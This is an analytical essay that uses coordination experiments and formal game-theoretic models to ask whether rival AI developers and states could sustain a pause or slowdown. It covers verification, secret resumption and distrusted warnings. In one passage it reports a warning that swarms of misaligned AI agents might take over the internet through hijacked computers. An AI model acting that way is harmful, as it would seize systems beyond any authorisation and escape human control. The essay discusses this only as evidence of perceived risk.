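Weakest-link experiments make players depend on one another. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), players repeatedly chose a level of effort without talking. Effort was costly, but everyone earned more when the lowest effort in the group was higher. Large groups fell to the lowest possible effort, whereas pairs did not.

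A simple example shows why group size matters so much. Suppose a high effort costs a player €1 more than a low one, and everyone receives an extra €2 if nobody chooses low. High effort is worthwhile if the chance that all the others choose it is above 50%. If players decide independently, each of the others must be more than 50% likely to choose high effort in a pair, 79% in a group of four and 95% in a group of 15.

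Repeating the game makes outcomes worse for a large group. Once one player chooses low effort, the group's minimum falls and the others are paying for extra effort that earns them nothing, so they have reason to lower theirs too. No player can then raise the minimum alone.

*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the other players will do. This is more worrying than a result about selfishness, because the players all wanted the same outcome and still failed to reach it. Nobody could gain by undercutting a group that was doing well, since lowering one's own effort also lowered the shared reward. AI developers have the same doubts about one another, and some could also profit by continuing while others halt.

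On the other hand, the players in 1990 could not talk. Carlsson and colleagues report in their review that most later studies have found that communication helps in coordination games. In their own weakest-link game in Vienna, pledges greatly improved results, and players were more likely to keep their pledges if others in the group had made similar ones.

However, the same review mentions a 2015 finding by Feltovich and Grossman that communication may help less in larger groups. It also mentions a 2012 finding by Cason and colleagues that communication can do harm when two groups compete and the members of each talk among themselves. Talks between AI companies in one country could have this effect if they helped the companies coordinate against companies in another. Talks among some of the rivals therefore can't replace talks that include all of them.

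Weakest-link experiments let one player ruin things for everyone, but they don't include a reward for getting ahead. In the Vienna experiment, a player who contributed nothing could save at most €6 and risked losing €15. A developer might accept a similar danger more readily if carrying on could also win it most of the market.

### Resources that may collapse

Fishing games resemble a halt more closely in another way, because players cooperate by leaving a profitable activity alone instead of paying into a fund. Any fish that one player leaves in the water can be caught by someone else. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) describes such a game, which 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast played in February 2016.

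The fishers played in groups of four that shared a stock of 50 fish. They could talk freely, but each chose a catch in private, and afterwards they saw only how many fish were left. Each fish was worth 500 pesos, about €0.15. After six ordinary rounds, the stock went back to 50 and the groups played ten more rounds without knowing how many there would be.

A quarter of the groups carried on as before. Another quarter learned that a climate event had created a tipping point, so that the stock would barely recover if fewer than 28 fish remained after a round's catch. In some of the remaining groups, the event had a 50% chance of striking in each round, and in the others the chance was somewhere between 10% and 90%.

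| Fish left after the catch | New fish without the climate event | New fish after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 to 27 | 10 | 1 |
| 28 to 34 | 10 | 10 |
| 35 to 45 | 5 | 5 |

With these numbers, a group gives up little by holding back. It can leave 20 fish if there is no tipping point, or 28 to stay safe if there is one, and catch ten in every later round either way. Staying safe reduces the catch only once, by eight fish, or two per person, so the total over ten rounds falls from 120 to 112.

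Cheating also does little for the cheater after the climate event. If a group is leaving 28 fish a round and one member takes four extra, 24 remain, and the group must go four rounds without fishing before the stock fully recovers. The cheater gains four fish but gives up a fair share of about ten. That loss depends on the others choosing to rebuild the stock, but the incentives are still very different from those in the AI race, in which a single unsafe move could win the whole prize.

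### What the fishers did

*Uncertainty can help protect local commons in the face of climate change* (Schill and Rocha, 2019) reports that groups facing a possible tipping point tended to leave more fish than groups without one. The median stock after fishing was 27 without a tipping point, about 29 with a certain one and 31 in both uncertain conditions. Five of the 16 groups without a tipping point used up their stock, while none of the 16 groups with unknown odds did. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 23.

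Schill and Rocha estimated that unknown odds of a tipping point raised the median stock by 7.6 fish, after adjusting for differences between communities and for how groups had played earlier. A 50% risk raised it by 5.9, though this estimate was less certain, and a definite tipping point raised it by only 2.2, which could easily be chance. They conclude, contrary to most earlier experiments, that uncertainty can help protect a shared resource.

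This result need not contradict the chip game, where uncertainty about the threshold's location destroyed cooperation. The fishers knew that any tipping point would be at 28 fish and were unsure only whether it existed. In the terms used for the climate games, this is closer to impact uncertainty, which did not harm cooperation in the chip game either.

Rocha and colleagues argue that telling people about possible tipping points matters more than working out precisely where they lie. Their experiment doesn't support this, because no group was unsure where the tipping point lay, so we can't know how the fishers would have coped with that uncertainty. People rarely have such knowledge outside the laboratory, and *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) notes that what they know about critical thresholds is often very ambiguous. AI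 developers face the same ambiguity, which makes their position harder than that of the fishers in the experiment.

Schill and Rocha suggest another reason why uncertainty did no harm. A fisher who saw the stock shrink in the groups with a certain tipping point could only blame the others. In the uncertain groups, the climate event might have caused the loss, so people had less reason to stop trusting one another. If this is right, better monitoring of AI developers also has a drawback, because it would expose small violations that might otherwise be mistaken for bad luck. That would still be a strange reason to monitor less when one large violation could be disastrous.

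Rocha and colleagues found that individual fishers caught less when a tipping point was possible, and cut back most when the risk was 50%. People whose groups made agreements more often also took a smaller share of the stock. Strict quotas seemed to work better than loose agreements such as a promise to fish less. A joint pause in AI development would probably need equally definite terms, since each developer could interpret a promise to be careful in its own favour.

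A group's home community affected the outcome at least as much as the odds did. Among the groups that faced a possible tipping point, the proportion that crossed it at some stage ranged from 25% in one community to about 90% in another. Living in the second community lowered the median stock by about ten fish compared with the first, which more than cancelled the benefit of unknown odds. The later version of the study, *Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds* (Schill and Rocha, 2023), also reports that unequal catches within a group could limit or eliminate the effect of the warning.

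In the laboratory game by Schill and colleagues, the probability of a collapse made no difference to how often groups took too much. However, IASC, an association for research on shared resources, reports that in a game with small-scale fishers in Colombia, uncertainty about climate change could make overfishing worse. Its explanation is that fishers feel less ashamed of acting selfishly when the future of the stock is uncertain anyway. An AI developer that thinks disaster may come whatever it does could use the same excuse.

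### The missing combination

Together, the experiments suggest that people hold back fairly well when they give up little by doing so, when they can talk to each other, and when cheating soon hurts the cheater. They do much worse when a small lead wins a large prize, or when success depends on every member of a large group that can't communicate. But the designs differ in so many ways that we can't say which feature is responsible.

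| Feature | AI race | Weakest-link games | Fishing games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for carrying on while others hold back | A lead that can win the whole prize | Only the cost saved | A larger catch |
| Who suffers if things go wrong | The unsafe winner | Everyone | Everyone |
| Can others make up for a careless player? | Not applicable, because the risk is private | No | Partly, by fishing less |
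| Can players talk? | No | In some experiments | Yes |
| Can players repair the damage? | No | Sometimes, in later rounds | Yes, if enough fish remain |

None of the three designs combines the two features that together make halting AI difficult: a lasting lead for whoever carries on, and an irreversible disaster that also strikes those who held back. Nor does any of them add an unknown threshold for disaster to that combination, or let the rivals negotiate while they race.

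A small change to the AI race could test the main part of this by having the setback wipe out both players' earnings instead of only the winner's. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player who stayed safe against a rival who was always unsafe would then average about half a point instead of 5.4. A single unsafe move against a safe rival would still raise the mover's average to about 99 points in a nine-round race, but it would now expose both players to a 10% chance of losing everything.

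## Formal models of AI rivals who share a catastrophe

None of the experiments combined a lasting lead with a shared disaster, but several economists and philosophers have built models that do. These models show when purely self-interested rivals would benefit from restraint, though not how people would behave.

Halting AI differs from paying into a fund in four ways. If one developer carries on, the others may be unable to make up for it, and it may gain their customers or a military advantage. Players see every payment, but a developer can hide what its newest systems can do. Finally, a group is safe once the fund reaches €120, while a pause in development leaves existing AI systems running, and these may already be dangerous.

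### The most reckless developer decides

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models the first two differences. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful, which raises the developer's chance of winning a prize. If any developer loosens its restrictions beyond some unknown level, a catastrophe strikes everyone, so the risk depends only on the loosest developer's choice. Catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth an amount that can differ between developers.

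A developer that is stricter than one of its rivals does not reduce the danger, which depends on the least restricted system. Its extra restrictions only lower its chance of winning, so it does better by loosening them to match the rival's. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others. Whether a given level can last depends entirely on the developer that values winning most, because it has the most to gain by loosening its restrictions further, so making the other developers more cautious does not affect whether that level lasts.

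Maximum recklessness by every developer is always an equilibrium. If all the others have dropped every restriction, a developer that stays cautious loses the prize without reducing the risk.

A safer equilibrium exists only if a small loosening is dangerous enough to deter the most eager developer. Polborn measures this with the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions loosen by 1%. For N developers, a prize worth π to the most eager one, and a number α for how strongly the contest favours the more powerful AI, the elasticity must be at least

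α × π × (N − 1) / (N² × (1 + π/N)).

Suppose α is 4 and π is 1, which means the most eager developer would accept an even chance of victory or catastrophe. If a developer with one equal rival loosens its restrictions by 10%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 59%. The elasticity must be at least 4 × 1/4 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, with two developers and 4 × 4/25 ÷ 1.2, or 0.53, with five.

If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the safest equilibrium has a catastrophe risk of 40% with two developers and about 35% with five. Two equal developers who took almost no risk would each expect 0.5, half the prize. At a risk of 40%, they each expect −0.1, which is worse than surviving with no prize. Even a small prize can lead to a risk this high if a slight advantage decides the contest. When the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, two developers accept a risk of about 7% if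 α is 3, but 42% if α is 30.

The safest equilibrium becomes safer with more rivals because each is less likely to win and so gains less from a little extra power, while a catastrophe is still just as bad for it. Two is the most dangerous number of developers when the prize is worth less than 1. When the prize is worth exactly 1, three developers are as dangerous as two.

Other models reach the opposite conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes disaster more likely if one of them succeeds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab also races harder when there are more labs, as long as the industry's total danger doesn't grow with their number. Each lab then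 adds a smaller part of the danger, so it has less reason to slow down. The effect of breaking up AI companies thus depends partly on whether the new companies would split the same resources and on how much danger each would add.

Polborn's result also concerns the safest equilibrium, which may not be the one developers would reach. In the weakest-link experiments, large groups that could not talk fell to the worst equilibrium, whereas pairs usually avoided it. Having many rivals could make a good agreement possible in theory but harder to reach.

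### Racing or keeping pace with safety

Developers choose only once in Polborn's model, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI does at full speed, and the firms are in danger only while the leading AI is ahead of safety research. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means advancing no faster than safety research once AI has caught up with it.

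For example, suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about a third. If both race, each firm's profit grows by about 10% a year. Safety research moves at half the speed of full-speed AI development, and once AI is ahead of it, the risk is the same no matter how far ahead.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow about five percentage points a year faster. When the annual risk of disaster is below 5%, the extra growth is worth the risk, and pacing can't last. When the risk is above 5%, both would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up about 25 percentage points of growth a year, because only its own development slows, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only when the annual risk is above 25%.

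| Annual risk | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 25% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 25% | Pace, because always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

At low risk, both firms prefer racing to joint pacing, so the game is the deadlock described earlier rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The rest of the world might strongly prefer pacing, since the firms count only their own lost profits. At intermediate risk, the game resembles an assurance game. If each firm can see what the other is doing, pacing can be an equilibrium whenever both prefer it to racing, even though a lead is valuable.

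However, the leader gives up its lead by pacing. In the model's main pacing equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits. The follower has no reason to slow down earlier, because a wider gap would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by contrast, one lab's restraint does not slow the race, because each of the others still gains as much from speeding up. Three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common limit on the share of resources devoted to research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace even without the limit.

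### Hidden progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that learn of a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new system. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't erase after finding out. If the risk is low enough that pacing depends on the threat of a renewed race, pacing can last only if firms learn of a rival's progress quickly.

The next table applies this to the same example, with firms that discount future profits at 20% a year. The last column shows a different limit, for two equally advanced firms whose AI is already ahead of safety research. They remain in danger during a pause, so they will pause only if safety research can catch up soon enough.

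| Annual risk | Longest delay in discovery at which pacing can last | Longest wait for safety research that the firms accept |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10% | 20 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 7 years | 4 years |

The exact figures depend on the invented profits, but the pattern shows that firms can tolerate more secrecy and a longer pause when they see a large danger. When the danger seems only slightly too great, a few months of hidden work can ruin an agreement. The last column shows that a pause can also come too late, because once AI is advanced enough, both firms would rather keep racing than wait through years of danger without growth.

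This version of the model assumes that hidden systems do no harm until a firm deploys them. That makes it less useful for the main worry of 2026, an AI that improves itself dangerously inside the company.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also studied firms that cannot restart development once they stop. If each firm can immediately see when its rival stops, there is a level of risk at which a firm can safely stop first, because its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If firms find out only after a delay, a firm that stops can't count on its rival learning of it in time, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

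Trust matters, as does visibility. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low, two sensible firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or never. If it is high, the chance that they race forever becomes very small.

Faster detection doesn't always help. When trust is moderate, a firm that can soon confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster detection solves this problem because the second firm then follows the first almost immediately. Moderately fast monitoring of AI companies could therefore be worse than slightly slower monitoring, though it's hard to say how fast real monitoring would be.

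### Why a pause may not last

Even good monitoring can become inadequate as a pause continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause but can each secretly resume. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and its rival doesn't catch it in time, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival catches it in time, the rival resumes too and both get 1.0.

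These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. A rival that cheats with a 32% chance of being discovered in time expects a payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it would get by pausing honestly. Any higher chance of discovery makes cheating the worse choice, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss most of it.

A pause becomes harder to enforce over time because computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes later can advance faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to overtake its paused rival if it cheated at the beginning, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on, and must search more intensively at greater cost. After about 19 months,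 deterring cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

Halving the cost of inspections extends this limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both countries do equally good safety research during the pause, the limit is about 25 months. These numbers illustrate the model and don't measure either country's real interests. The mechanism is plausible, though, and suggests that a pause should also limit growth in computing power.

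The value of a pause also depends on whether the first country to complete the transition to very advanced AI ends the danger from the other. In the same example, a joint two-year pause reduces the risk of catastrophe to 7% if it does. If the other country must complete the transition on its own, the risk is 79%, so two years of safety research achieve little when only one country learns enough to proceed safely.

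### Warnings that rivals distrust

Rival AI developers may also doubt one another's warnings. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two labs each have private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it and whether to begin a costly safety project. Each lab would benefit if the other slowed down, so each may suspect the other of exaggerating. Both then demand very strong evidence before they act, for fear of losing their place in the race, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

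Sharing only the most alarming evidence makes this worse by undermining trust in everything else the lab shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check it independently.

But even a true and verified warning can lead rivals to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) starts from the fact that a lab must observe a dangerous capability before it can prove that the capability exists. Rivals may therefore infer from the proof that the lab has made progress. In one of the model's equilibria, paying labs to report dangers produces more warnings but also makes each warning more likely to speed up a rival. Reporting through a confidential channel to a narrower audience can greatly reduce this reaction.

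Together, the two models imply that a rival will believe a lab's warning more readily if it can check the details, but those details may show the rival how to catch up. A trusted outside evaluator could reduce this problem by confirming the danger without revealing how the lab discovered it.

### The case for an assurance game

A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the clearest argument that rivals could keep an agreement because they want to. If neither side builds a superintelligent AI, each gets zero. If one side builds it, that side either wins or causes a catastrophe. Pausing is therefore the best reply to a pausing rival when the probability of catastrophe is above

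value of winning / (value of winning + cost of catastrophe).

The dividing line is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The 37.5% in the two-developer example comes from the same formula, with 60 to gain and 100 to lose.

The formula doesn't include the harm from losing the race, because there is no race to lose while the rival is pausing. Fear of defeat is therefore no reason to break the agreement. This is a good answer to the claim that the horror of losing makes agreement impossible.

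But the more a side fears losing, the surer it must be that its rival will pause before it will pause itself. Suppose winning is worth 10, catastrophe is worth −90, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and two racers are equally likely to win. If losing the race is worth −10, a side should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will pause. If losing is worth −50, it must be at least 71% sure. Inspections and a record of honest dealing could give each side this confidence.

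Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about states. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table gives the results of their formulas for two equally capable states, with the harm from a catastrophe expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Conditions | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if the cost is above |
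|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, and speed usually decides the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, and speed matters less | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30% of the prize, and speed usually decides the race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The game is an assurance game when the harm from catastrophe lies between the two limits. If catastrophe would kill most people, that harm should be well above the lower limit for any government that values its citizens' lives.

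Unequal rivals behave differently. Suppose the conditions in the first row hold, but one state is far enough ahead to have a 95% chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader then pauses regardless of what its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The trailing state races if the loss from a catastrophe would be less than about 3.9 times the value of the prize, because cutting corners gives it a better chance of winning.

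The "moratorium" in this model amounts to slow and careful development, because a pausing state can still win, with an AI that is certain to be safe. A state that stopped completely would give up the prize for as long as the stop lasted, so it would need a stronger reason to stop.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries, one of which is certain to build human-level AI first. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace of development, and if either accelerates, both suffer a loss from the extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this loss is smaller than what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone, and an assurance game if it is larger.

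Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Accelerating then gains the country 16 (20% of the 80-point difference), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 16. If the loser got 60, that cutoff would fall to 8. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore make restraint possible even if countries feared the danger no more than before.

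Abraham and colleagues also examine a repeated version, in which countries can retaliate. Cooperation is easier when human-level AI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the countries then care more about what they earn before it arrives. Once it seems close, the threat of future retaliation deters them less, which is a reason to negotiate early.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the most pessimistic argument, which is that the size of a catastrophe doesn't affect whether a country prefers to deploy first or second, because the catastrophe hurts both countries equally. Suppose safe deployment is worth 100 to the first country and nothing to the second, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 500. The first country expects 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and the second expects −100. If each would lose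 5,000 instead, the figures are −930 and −1,000, so going first is still better by 70.

A country that considers itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival would have a 30% chance of causing the smaller catastrophe, it expects −150 from going second, so its advantage from going first rises to 120. This advantage grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear it most may race hardest if they also think they are the most careful.

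The arithmetic is right, but the example compares only going first with going second. If neither country deploys, both get zero, which is better than −30. A country that could rely on its rival to wait would also wait, so including this third possibility turns the example into an assurance game. Tan defends leaving it out by arguing that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. This may be a realistic forecast, but it assumes that cooperation fails, which is what the model seems to prove.

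A better argument for the prisoner's dilemma is that the decision may fall to companies, which can't lose more than their whole value. Suppose a company is worth 100 now and would be worth 500 if it won the race. Winning gains it 400, and a catastrophe costs it 100 however many people die. By the LessWrong post's formula, it would race alone at any risk of catastrophe below 80%. If the loser of the race also went bankrupt, two such companies would prefer racing to a joint pause at any risk below 60%, which is deadlock again. The same race could therefore be an assurance game for governments but a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock for shareholders.

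The other important assumption is whether a second dangerous project adds to the risk of the first. In Conitzer's game, starting recursive self-improvement benefits only the party that starts it and harms the other only through the danger it creates. Suppose a second process adds half as much damage as the first. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when the damage from one process is between two thirds of its benefit and the whole benefit, and an assurance game when the damage is between one and two times the benefit. Above twice the benefit, neither party should start, even if the other does.

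If the second process adds no damage, a prisoner's dilemma can't occur in this game, because whenever starting benefits one party, both are better off if both start. A prize taken from the rival would make the dilemma possible again, as in the two-developer example.

The assurance game therefore seems the better description when decision-makers take most of the harm into account, can see each other's work and don't regard the rival's next step as inevitable. These conditions are hard to meet, but governments can influence all three. A prisoner's dilemma or deadlock is more likely among companies that consider only their own losses, especially if they can hide their progress.

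### Stopping development and switching off a system

Most of these models concern development or deployment, and few could also describe a decision to switch off an AI that is already running.

| Model | What holding back means | Could it describe switching off? |
|---|---|---|
| Polborn | Stricter limits on an AI | Yes, if switching off is the strictest limit |
| Conitzer | Not starting recursive self-improvement | Yes, if people can still stop the process in time |
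| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Developing more slowly or pausing | No, because existing systems keep running and may be dangerous |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Ending development for good | No, because existing systems are safe |
| Gan | Pausing development | No, because some danger from existing systems remains |
| Abraham and colleagues | Developing at the normal pace | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Developing slowly and safely | No |
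| Tan | Not deploying first | No, because deployment ends the game |

Switching off is different because it costs a company its present income as well as future growth. Suppose a company is worth 20 times its annual profit and a catastrophe would destroy it. Switching off for a month costs one month's profit, so it pays if the system's annual risk of causing the catastrophe is above one in 20, or 5%. For a company worth ten times its annual profit, the risk would have to be above 10%. Companies that expect more future profit relative to their current profit therefore have reason to switch off at lower levels of risk.

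This calculation assumes that switching off removes the danger and that the customers come back. If a rival keeps running a system with the same flaw, a company that switches off loses income without removing the danger. Each company then needs to know that the other has switched off too, as it would with a pause in development. Companies may find it easier to agree on switching off a running system than on pausing development, because the evidence of danger is more concrete and they can switch the system back on if the alarm proves false.

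## Evidence from outside the laboratory

We can't learn directly from the experiments or the models what companies and governments would do. Climate change offers a partial check, because countries have negotiated since 1992 over a danger whose exact threshold nobody knows. They promised less than they needed to, as we would expect from the chip game. An older treaty on the ozone layer did much better, for reasons that are relevant to AI.

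### Climate pledges and the ozone treaty

In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries agreed that global warming should stay below 2 °C, but each chose its own cuts in emissions. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that these pledges virtually guaranteed that the world would miss the target. When the students in their experiment didn't know the threshold, they also proposed too little, and they contributed even less than they proposed.

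The resemblance only weakly supports Barrett and Dannenberg's theory. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma without any catastrophe also leads to weak pledges, and so does a quarrel over who should pay. Both researchers also knew how Copenhagen had turned out before they published, so they were not predicting it.

Their one prediction was that countries might emit even more than they had pledged. But according to official figures, the European Union and China both met their main targets for 2020. Unlike the students, who broke their large promises, these governments kept theirs, though they had promised less than the climate required. A likely reason is that governments have a reputation to protect, and students in a single game have very little. If AI companies are like governments in this respect, we should worry more that their promises are too small than that they will break them.

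The Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals most harmful to the ozone layer, with nearly every country taking part. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a country will want to join if it expects others to join and would lose more from such restrictions than it would gain by free riding.

In the chip game, the penalty for breaking a pledge would have to exceed €8. That is what a player gains by buying only the cheap chips when the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips and everyone has pledged the 20 needed to be safe. If the others could take €9 from anyone who broke a pledge, keeping it would be the better choice, even though nobody knew any more about the threshold, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

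Barrett and Dannenberg also mention MARPOL, a treaty that reduced how much oil tankers release into the sea. It set a technical standard that each country had more reason to adopt as more countries adopted it. An AI equivalent might be a rule that hospitals, banks and governments buy only from developers whose work outside evaluators have examined. As more buyers adopted the rule, a developer that refused outside evaluation would lose more sales.

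Access to advanced chips could give countries a reason to join an AI agreement, as access to trade did for the Montreal Protocol. But Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they may slow its progress but give it no reason to join. For the controls to work as the Protocol's trade restrictions did, at least some of them would have to end once China joined an agreement and complied with it.

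Agreements between rivals also need terms that each side can check. Gan notes that past agreements on nuclear arms and ozone had such terms, and that cooperation is easier when the players are few and the shared stake is large. A pause between the United States and China would involve few players and a large shared stake. But Gan also cites research suggesting that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory has stopped work may also learn how its best systems operate.

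### How dangerous the rivals think AI is

In the experiments, groups usually cooperated more when disaster was more likely. What AI developers say about the danger is hard to turn into a probability. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". But in September 2026 he warned that within six to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

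OpenAI has also become more openly worried. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business report, the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it if humanity would lose control over its own future.

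Gan reports a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if development continues at full speed. The probability falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. These figures are judgments made for a scenario, and Gan uses them only as an illustration.

In the two-developer example with a single shared danger, a developer that accepts the 75% figure should halt if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to halt. But a developer that thinks the risk is very small should run whatever its rival does. A company that trusts itself to be careful may therefore see no reason to stop, even if it would consider the same system very dangerous in a rival's hands.

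The US government has shown less concern than the companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that legislation has largely stalled. In late September, Trump met the heads of the leading AI firms at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government's position may change after January, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House could still resist a bill.

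Many employees of AI companies want tools to slow AI development. The published version of their statement calling for these tools, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,386 signatures. The signatories are experts with money and careers at stake, so their worry deserves some weight. But most of them don't decide when their company stops, and they asked for the option of slowing down, which people with many different views of the risk could support.

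### How much restraint would be enough

Uncertainty about the threshold harmed cooperation most in the chip game, and AI developers face a great deal of it. Amodei thinks that slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees, arguing in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. One of the group's plans includes a five-year pause. All of them want to slow down, but they differ severalfold about how much restraint is needed.

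They also lack an agreed way to measure it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI proposes a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The ceiling would rise as confidence in safety grew, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase. One possible yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

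OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains by reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

If each laboratory measures capability differently, rivals can't tell how much restraint the others are showing, even when everyone is honest. That would put them in a worse position than the students, who didn't know how many chips would keep them safe but could all count chips.

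Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could probably measure computing power more easily than they could judge what a model can do, but rivals still wouldn't know the threshold at which the danger begins. They would have only an agreed target, and missing it by a little wouldn't by itself cause a disaster. They would therefore need penalties like those in the ozone treaty to make the target worth meeting.

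In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks that slowing to 50 isn't enough, because the driver doesn't know where the edge is, and that Amodei's latest offer amounts to slowing to 85. The comparison illustrates threshold uncertainty well, but it leaves out the best argument for slowing down, which is that researchers may use the time to find the edge. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how fast they learn, which Lifland and Amodei disagree about.

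Amodei also argues that a pause in 2023 made no sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In the standard game, by contrast, a euro paid in round one counts as much as a euro paid in round ten. If Amodei is right, AI developers had a better reason to wait than the students did. But by his own account that reason no longer applies, since he describes the current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

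### What the companies have promised

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported Amodei's September call to slow down. Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing AI did not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Later that month, six firms signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

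| Who | What they promised or proposed | Condition | Amount of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To delay pretraining of its next model | Longer if the model's safety standards are not met by January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | To wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | An experiment | 14 days |
| Anthropic | To stop | If it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely | Complete |
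| OpenAI | Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Shared standards for the industry | Not stated |
| Six firms | Controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary | None |

Anthropic's two small commitments are for definite amounts, which rivals could match or add to. Its promise of a complete stop depends on what the company believes, and outsiders can't tell when those beliefs meet the condition for stopping. A company that would lose a great deal by changing its mind also has a motive to keep its current beliefs.

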